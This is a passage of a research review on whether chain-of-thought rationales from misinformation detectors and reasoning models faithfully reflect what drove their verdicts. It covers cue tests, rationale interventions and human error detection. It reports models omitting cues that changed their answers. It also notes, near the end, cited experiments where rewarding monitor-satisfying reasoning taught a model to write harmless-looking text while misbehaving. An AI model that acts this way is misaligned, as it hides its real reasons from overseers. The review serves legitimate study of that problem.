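Trained detectors can also pick up irrelevant cues from their training data. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on text-only misinformation in *Truth over Tricks* by reversing a pattern between training and testing. In the sentiment test, for example, most fake items in the training data might be negative in tone and most real ones positive, while the test data has the opposite pattern. The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a small language model, after ordinary training and after training on the misleading pattern. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is to a language model.

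| Cue | Pheme | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.7% → 31.0% | 90.0% → 85.0% | 47.6% → 57.1% |
| Style | 85.4% → 70.7% | 92.9% → 85.7% | 82.5% → 70.0% |
| Topic | 79.7% → 64.1% | 100% → 94.3% | 88.2% → 85.3% |
| Perplexity | 82.5% → 42.1% | 97.1% → 77.1% | 79.1% → 25.6% |

The percentages seem to be based on only a few dozen items (47.6% and 57.1% are 10 and 12 out of 21), so the smaller differences mean little. The drops on Pheme for sentiment and perplexity are too large to be explained by small samples.

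The effect was stronger when the researchers had a language model rewrite the items to add the cue. With added sentiment, BERT's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 78.1% to 9.1%. A detector that followed only the cue would score close to zero because the test data reverse the pattern.

The scores of two prompted language models changed little, from 53.9% to 51.9% for Mistral and from 58.8% to 52.6% for Llama 3. Wan and colleagues conclude that such models are robust to shortcuts. But neither model had trained on the misleading data, so neither had a chance to learn the pattern, and both started not far above 50%.

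That work did not examine rationales. Still, the usual way of training a detector to explain its verdicts could produce the omission that cue tests look for. The student model can learn from the labels that negative posts tend to be fake, but the teacher's rationales, written to justify those labels, will discuss facts and shadows in images. The student could then base its verdicts on tone while imitating the teacher's explanations, which leave tone out.

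Image-text benchmarks allow another shortcut, which is to use only the picture or only the text. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, had three people examine 300 items each from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. They judged that the picture alone was enough to decide 15% of the Fakeddit items and 13% of the MMFakeBench items, and the text alone 10% and 13%. About three quarters needed both. (The researchers' automatic method agreed with these judgements 79% and 83% of the time, not far above the 75% and 74% from always answering "both".)

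Such items aren't necessarily flawed. One of their examples is the caption "Adolf Hitler comes back to life", which anyone can reject without a picture. But a VLM might write a careful comparison of picture and caption even though the caption alone had determined its verdict.

### Mention rates depend on who reads the reasoning

Young provides the broadest recent figures on how often models acknowledge a cue, though only for text-only exam questions. The study tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the one the cue suggested.

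Young used two systems to check the same reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the cue. The other searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", then passed only the remaining cases to three language models for the same judgement. The table gives both mention rates for the five text-based cues.

| Cue | Influenced answers | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and three models |
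|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The overall rates differ by 12.9 points, though Young warns against treating any such figure as an absolute measurement. The gap is widest for an expert's opinion, which is probably the most similar of the five cues to one in a news item. A model that writes "the professor believes B, but let me work it out" and then answers B passes the phrase search, even if it never attributes its answer to the professor.

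The relative rankings in the table are not stable across the two systems, although Young writes that they are. An expert's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the other system. But both systems place DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale near the top (89.9% and 97.6%) and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash at the bottom (39.7% and 37.1%).

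Chance may explain part of the low rate for the model's supposed earlier answer. The sixth cue only moved the suggested answer to the first position, and 186 of about 6,000 answers changed to it. If about that many would change by chance under any cue, as many as 186 of the 650 answers counted as influenced by the supposed earlier answer may have changed by chance. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

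A rougher count based on keywords found that models mentioned the cue somewhere in their thinking in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short final answer will leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, people who see only a fact-checking service's final explanation would usually not learn about the cue.

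### The same answer to opposite questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) used plain factual questions, again without images, rather than artificial exam questions with planted hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where answering "no" to both is a contradiction, and collected ten responses to each question.

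Gemini 2.5 Flash showed this problem when comparing the locations of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south" isn't meaningful for places on different continents and wrongly answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks acceptable on its own, but the model seems to have picked whichever one supported a "no".

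A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Unfaithful reasoning was uncommon by this measure, but a looser threshold would count more pairs as unfaithful.

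These rates, which look much lower than Young's, are shares of a different total. Young's figure of about 30% is the share of influenced answers that did not credit the cue, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs of questions, including those with no sign of bias. Unacknowledged influence occurred in about 10% of all Young's runs with a text cue.

Their method would also work on news, and it needs no planted cue. A researcher could ask a VLM "Is this item real?" in one session and "Is this item fake?" in another. If the VLM answers "yes" to both and gives a sensible argument each time, it is probably biased towards answering "yes". With news, the two answers would be harder to interpret, because a photograph with missing context can support reasonable arguments on both sides.

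### What an omission proves

When an answer reliably changes with a cue that the rationale doesn't mention, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer. It therefore doesn't meet Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires a rationale to include every critical cause. The reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer, since a cue can change a decision that was already close.

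A rationale that passes a cue test may still be unfaithful, because the test covers only the cues that someone thought to try. A detector that ignores logos and acknowledges the influence of expert opinions might still respond to capital letters without mentioning them. A cue test also doesn't establish that the written steps produced the answer, so other researchers edit the rationale itself. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one.

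### A publisher's logo as the cue

*Brand-as-Memory* shows that a logo can change a VLM's judgement, which is the first half of a cue test for news. The full test described below is a proposal.

Each news item would appear in four versions that differ only in one corner of the picture, which would show either no logo or the logo of an invented outlet, a reputable outlet, or an outlet known for fabrications. Half the items would be real and half fake. The VLM would judge each version several times, writing its reasons before its verdict.

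The invented logo is a control, because adding anything to a picture may change a VLM's verdict. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen VLMs labelled sentences under instructions to ignore the accompanying image. Adding an image changed about 20% of the labels, whether the image matched the sentence or was misleading. When the matching and misleading images led to different labels, the label moved towards what the image showed only 37% of the time. If a verdict changes as much with an invented logo as with a famous one, the change is weak evidence about trust in the outlet.

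Two people would read the rationales for items whose verdict consistently differs between the reputable and the disreputable outlet, and record whether each rationale cites the logo as a reason, mentions it but dismisses it, or leaves it out. They should also read rationales for items whose verdict stayed the same, because citing the logo as a reason is also misleading when changing it makes no difference.

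The test would need a fairly large set of items. If the outlet changes the verdict on 10% of 500 items, only 50 cases count toward the mention rate, and a rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of about ±14 points. Repeating the test with the outlet's name in the caption would show whether VLMs judging news, like those in the depth test, mention a cue more often when it is in the text.

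## Altering the rationale, the verdict or the image

Cue tests change the input and check whether the rationale mentions the change. Researchers can also intervene later, changing the rationale, the verdict or part of the picture to see whether the rest changes too. With the invented Hollen bridge item, they could replace the sentence about the shadows with "The shadows look normal" and ask for the verdict again. If the model still answers "fake", its verdict probably didn't depend on the shadows.

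### Four ways to damage the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that much later work adapts. They had a 175-billion-parameter language model answer multiple-choice questions without pictures, and collected 100 rationales per question, mostly three to six sentences long. They then interfered with the rationales in four ways:

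- They cut the rationale off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
- They had a model that couldn't see the question reword the opening, and again let the original model continue.
- They replaced the whole rationale with dots.

For the first test, let $s(t)$ be the share of answers that match the original when the model has only a fraction $t$ of its rationale. The score is the area over that curve:

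$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - s(t)\big)\,dt$$

A score near zero means the model would have given the same answer wherever the rationale stopped. The second test uses the same score, with $t$ marking where the mistake occurs.

| Task | Cutting the rationale | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without and with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43% |
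| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96% |

How much the model depended on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved its accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Similarly, in LEMMA's comparison on Fakeddit, GPT-4V called far fewer posts fake when it reasoned before answering, but its accuracy barely changed. A small accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that a detector doesn't depend on its rationale.

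The misconceptions task is probably the closest of these to judging a news claim, and the model depended only modestly on its reasoning there. Rewording the rationales made almost no difference to accuracy on any task, which counts against the idea that models hide useful information in their phrasing. Filler dots gave no gain either, though Gekhman and colleagues later got a small gain from a repeated filler phrase with a newer model.

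When an alteration doesn't change the answer, the result is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have several internal routes to the same answer, so another may take over when a researcher removes one. They also warn that the answer may change only because the edited reasoning looks unlike anything the model would write. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but couldn't certify a rationale as faithful.

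### Does the score just measure accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on a simpler score, how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

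Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that this score may partly measure how well a model does the task. Suppose a detector chooses between two verdicts and is right on 85% of news items both with and without reasoning. Its verdicts differ only where exactly one is wrong, so they can differ on at most 30% of the items. A detector that guesses both times will change its verdict on about half. The better detector therefore looks less faithful, even if it made full use of every rationale it wrote.

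Bentham and colleagues tested three other families of models and found some similar trends, but not at one particular size. In one family, the models began to change their answers less often above 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. They also noticed that some small models kept their answers only because they favoured a certain letter. To correct for this, they divided the same-answer rate $U$ by $N$, the share of questions on which a model without reasoning picks the same letter after someone shuffles the options:

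$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

The raw score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy across models and tasks ($R^2 = 0.025$), but the corrected score had a strong one ($R^2 = 0.74$). Bentham and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the whole approach.

The correction probably creates much of that relationship. With four options, a model that always answers "A" has $U = 1$ and $N = 1$, so its score is 1. A model that always answers correctly also has $U = 1$, but after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so its score is 4. The scores differ even though reasoning never changed either model's answer. The 0.74 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the simpler argument about two accurate sets of verdicts still holds.

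*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a removal test only to rationales that a cue test has already classed as unfaithful. It replaces the whole rationale with three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes. A rationale can pass because it influenced the answer, even if it omits a hint that also influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues' definition would not count such a rationale as faithful.

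### Fixing the verdict before the reasons

Researchers can also fix the verdict and see what reasons the model gives for it. Masked diffusion models make it easy to do this or to fix the reasons and see the verdict, because a researcher can fix any part of the output and let the model fill in the rest. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and first fills in those it is most confident about, and each word depends on the words already in place on both sides.

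Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used this approach to study text-only fact-checking. The model, LLaDA-8B, received real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, along with evidence written as questions and answers. It had to label each claim true or false and write a justification of about 48 tokens.

LLaDA scored 86.2% when prompted to give the verdict first and 89.0% when prompted to give the justification first. In both cases it filled in the verdict within the first few steps, well before it had finished the justification, even when the verdict came last in the text.

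Devasier then kept the verdict blank until LLaDA had filled in a set share of the output.

| Share filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter of the tokens made no difference, probably because they were mostly formatting. After that, LLaDA often favoured the right verdict at first but moved away from it as the justification grew, which Devasier calls "refinement drift". With the longest delay, LLaDA's accuracy fell to about that of a detector that always answers "false", since the accuracy figures published for each class imply that about 71% of the claims are false.

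In the next test, Devasier forced the verdict to be wrong and let LLaDA write a justification around it. Another language model then classified the justifications. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, LLaDA rationalised the wrong verdict, with faulty logic in 37% of all cases, invented facts in 13%, and some other problem in 6%.

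One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence included her confirmation but not the date. When LLaDA was made to defend the verdict "false", it wrote that the date was wrong and that the confirmation took place on September 26. In another case, according to the evidence, Jammu and Kashmir had never been on the UN Security Council's agenda, but LLaDA treated this as proof that the UN had removed it from a list of disputes.

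Finally, Devasier reversed the test, keeping these justifications and blanking out the verdict, along with giveaway words such as "true" and "refuted". LLaDA's accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people and 86.2% in ordinary use, with its own uncorrupted justifications.

The corrupted set includes the 44% of justifications that argued for the right answer, so a model that followed every justification would still have got many claims right. LLaDA also answered "false" most of the time, for 83% of the true claims and 73% of the false ones. The higher rate for true claims suggests that the justifications did push its verdicts in the wrong direction. A cleaner comparison would use LLaDA's ordinary justifications with the same giveaway words blanked out, since the gaps alone may have caused errors.

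### An early verdict that still depends on the reasons

It may seem contradictory that LLaDA settles its verdict before writing its reasons, yet changes the verdict when the reasons change. But while the verdict is blank, LLaDA keeps re-estimating it from the claim and evidence $x$ and the words $r_S$ filled in so far:

$$P(y \mid x, r_S)$$

LLaDA's estimate of the verdict is usually right at the start, before any of the justification is written. In ordinary use, LLaDA fills in the verdict at about that point, so most of the justification comes too late to affect the verdict. When a researcher keeps the verdict blank, the estimate keeps shifting with each new word, including the wrong ones. A model that can use a justification therefore may not have used the one it printed.

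This may not carry over to models that write from left to right. If such a model reasons first, it can't write its verdict early and fill in the reasons afterwards. It may lean towards an answer long before the end, as Scalena and colleagues found, but a mistake anywhere in the rationale could still change the verdict. Devasier also tested only one diffusion model, with short justifications and the evidence already supplied. Results might differ on harder items that need several dependent steps.

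### False starts and false captions in VLMs

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, ran similar interventions on models that do write from left to right. They tested five open VLMs that developers had built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using reinforcement learning to train them to reason. The questions were about spatial relations in pictures and did not involve news.

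They first suppressed the reasoning by giving each model an empty thought and asking for the answer. Across the five models and five test sets, accuracy rose in 12 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. Only two changes were larger than 2.3 points, and both were gains. This suggests the models mostly didn't need to write out their reasoning to answer these questions.

Yet when the researchers started a model's reasoning with a false statement that pointed to a wrong option and let the model continue, accuracy fell substantially. Adding "But I think" after the false statement recovered some of the loss. As with LLaDA, the reasoning could still change a model's answer even though the model could do without it.

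Some models kept a high accuracy despite the false start, but their reasoning often ended on one option while their final answer was another. Of the models tested, those least affected by the false statements contradicted themselves most, even without a false start. One of them, SpaceR, seems to have answered from the picture regardless of its reasoning. The probability it gave to the right option under normal conditions predicted very well which questions it would still answer correctly after a false start (0.945, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The figure was only 0.637 for Vision-R1, which followed the planted reasoning more closely.

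Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between reasoning and answer, and make clear that this is not Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word. The distinction matters here too, because REFORM's parallel decoders can generate a rationale that agrees with a verdict it did not help produce.

In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the answers less consistent with the reasoning. Rewarding agreement between the two restored consistency, but combining that reward with training on misleading examples made training unstable and did little to improve robustness.

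The researchers also tried false captions, the intervention closest to a fake news item, and accuracy dropped again. The closed models they tested (o3, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini Pro) were more robust and often detected the conflict between caption and picture, but they did not always resolve it correctly. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket", which made the picture fit the caption. A VLM that does this with news could miss an out-of-context photograph by adjusting its description of the photograph to match the text.

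The closed models also contradicted themselves less after beginning with a false statement. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers could insert the statement directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the closed models to begin with it.

### RFEval: following a false argument or openly rejecting it

A model given false reasoning can follow it to the wrong answer, or generate text that identifies the error and reach a different answer. In both cases, the text is consistent with the answer. A rationale is misleading when it supports one answer and the model gives another without explanation.

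Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, turned this into a test with 7,186 text-only items, ranging from mathematics to legal decisions and claims about tables. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, which the researchers placed at the start of the tested model's reasoning. If $o$ is the normal output and $o'$ the output after the planted argument, the model passes when

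$$\chi(o) = 1, \qquad \chi(o') = 1, \qquad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if the output never switches sides without explaining why, and $\kappa$ is 1 if the planted argument changed the side taken by either the reasoning or the answer. The results include only items where the planted argument opposed the model's original reasoning.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the outputs failed. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73.3% passing, and Magistral-Small did worst, with 26.1%. Pass rates were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for legal decisions (70.2%). On claims about scientific tables, the task most like fact-checking, 57.9% passed on average, but pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 89.8% across models, so a fact-checking service would learn little from the average about the model it uses.

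The definition is harsh on a model that reads the planted argument, explains the flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer. Because neither has changed sides, $\kappa$ is zero and the response counts as a failure, although a good fact-checker would do the same. Han and colleagues report that most failures came from unexplained switches, so such responses probably account for a minority of the 49.7%.

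Their results also bear on the objection about disguised accuracy. After they adjusted for differences between models and tasks, accuracy and pass rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09, which chance could easily produce), so a score need not track accuracy.

Training mattered more. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation training lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for one model family and from 61.4% to 50.9% for another. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in VLMs. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the usual rewards, which check the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning that leads to the answer is coherent.

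### EviDet: keeping or removing parts of the picture

Researchers can test which parts of a picture an image detector's verdict depends on by altering the picture instead of the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this intervention into training in *EviDet*. Their detector classifies images as real, fully AI-generated or tampered, without using any news text.

EviDet divides the picture into a grid of 1,024 patches. It shrinks and restores the image at several scales, measures how the fine detail changes, and combines this with features from a general image encoder. From these it gives each patch $i$ an evidence score $e_i$ between 0 and 1, then classifies the picture from a weighted average of the patch features $f_i$:

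$$F = \frac{\sum_i (1+e_i)\,f_i}{\sum_i (1+e_i)}$$

A patch with the highest score counts only twice as much as one with the lowest, so the scores alone don't show what the verdict depends on. During training, EviDet therefore also classifies each fake image once using mostly the high-scoring patches and once using mostly the others. The training objective rewards a high probability of "fake" in the first case and a clear drop in the second.

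The researchers tested the finished detector with only the top-scoring patches, then with those patches removed. The table compares the drop in the probability of "fake" with the drop when the same number of patches was chosen in other ways.

| How the patches were chosen | Fall when keeping only these | Fall when removing these |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM, a standard way to highlight influential regions | 0.263 | 0.176 |
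| The image encoder's attention | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| EviDet's evidence scores | 0.065 | 0.788 |

Keeping random patches preserved the probability of "fake" as well as keeping the top-scoring ones, so the "keeping" test hardly distinguishes them. Removing the top-scoring patches, however, lowered that probability by 0.788 on average (last column), while removing random ones barely affected it. When the scores came from a version trained without the keep-and-remove step, removing the top-scoring patches lowered it by only 0.040. EviDet's training seems to have made the detector depend on the patches it highlights.

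Accuracy on the main test was 99.4% with the keep-and-remove step and 92.6% without it. With the step, accuracy was only 70.5% on TriDF, an unfamiliar set of images on which Zhang and colleagues also scored the explanations.

A VLM writes those explanations after the detector has decided. It receives the detector's features, the verdict and the evidence scores, but not the picture in its usual form. At each step, EviDet calculates the probability of a candidate word $v$ with the evidence scores and again with all of them set to zero, and favours words that become more likely with the scores:

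$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{with}}(v) + \alpha\big(\log p_{\text{with}}(v) - \log p_{\text{without}}(v)\big)$$

This lowered the share of the forgery signs mentioned that people had not found in the images, from 0.73 to 0.54. However, 84% of the explanations still contained at least one such sign.

Even a perfect score on that measure would not show that the explanation describes what the detector responded to, because the evidence scores show only which parts of the image the detector used. Suppose the detector relies on a patch at the edge of an edited football player because the fine detail changes oddly when the image shrinks, but the explanation says that the player's outline is blurred. The explanation points to the right place, and the outline may well be blurred, but the blur need not have affected the verdict. As with the jawline in the REFORM example, researchers could test this by sharpening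 the outline and leaving the other traces alone, and then doing the reverse.

### Readers notice contradictions more than gaps

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in VLM reasoning to see whether people would notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a rationale and a moral judgement. Some rationales had no planted error. Others left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

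| Rationale | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Six VLMs that received the same rationales shared a weakness in detecting missing steps. They caught only 30–68% of these, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details. Asking specifically about missing steps raised one detection rate to 90%, but also led to half of the sound rationales being flagged. This would be a problem for anyone who wants a second model to check a detector's reasoning.

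In the study by Park and colleagues, people who noticed an error in the rationale trusted the system less than those who missed it, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12. Those who missed it trusted the system about as much as people whose rationale had no error. Park and colleagues describe trust as decoupled from error detection, but their figures support the narrower claim that trust followed the errors readers noticed, which often differed from the errors present. Trust was much more closely tied to whether readers agreed with the judgement (a correlation of 0.82) than to noticing errors.

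Tone had a similar effect. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the rationales with cautious wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, while their trust hardly changed. These figures appear to include the rationales without errors, so part of the difference may come from fewer false alarms with confident wording.

Unlike with moral judgements, a reader can sometimes check news against the facts. But checking the facts won't reveal a cause that the rationale never mentions, such as the capitals in the Hollen caption, and a coherent paragraph about shadows gives no obvious sign that anything is missing.

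### Poor evidence of causes, useful for catching errors

Barez and colleagues argue that CoT is not enough to explain a model's decision unless someone verifies that the reasoning produced it. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about CoT and found that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed. They cite a detector of rumours in short videos, which writes a rationale for each verdict, as one example of work that presents CoT as making a system interpretable.

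They also present the case for keeping CoT and accept part of it. Even an incomplete account of a model's computation is useful to someone monitoring the model if it reveals problems often enough to be worth reading. On harder tasks, a model may also need to write down intermediate results to reach the answer. If so, a news detector that has to combine several search results probably depends more on its written steps than one that only has to judge an absurd caption.

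Much of a rationale's value to a fact-checker is that its statements can be checked one by one. LLaDA's rationale wrongly dates Barrett's confirmation to September 26, an error anyone can find by looking up the date. That error is a good reason to send the item for review, even if the date did not influence the verdict. Finding no such error is a weaker reason to trust the verdict, because people and models often miss what a rationale leaves out.

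Developers can also weaken this use of CoT through training. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for reasoning that satisfied a monitor taught it to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. No one has shown this for news detectors, but a consistency reward like REFORM's carries a milder version of the risk because it discourages contradictions. In Park and colleagues' study, contradictions were the planted errors that participants noticed most often.
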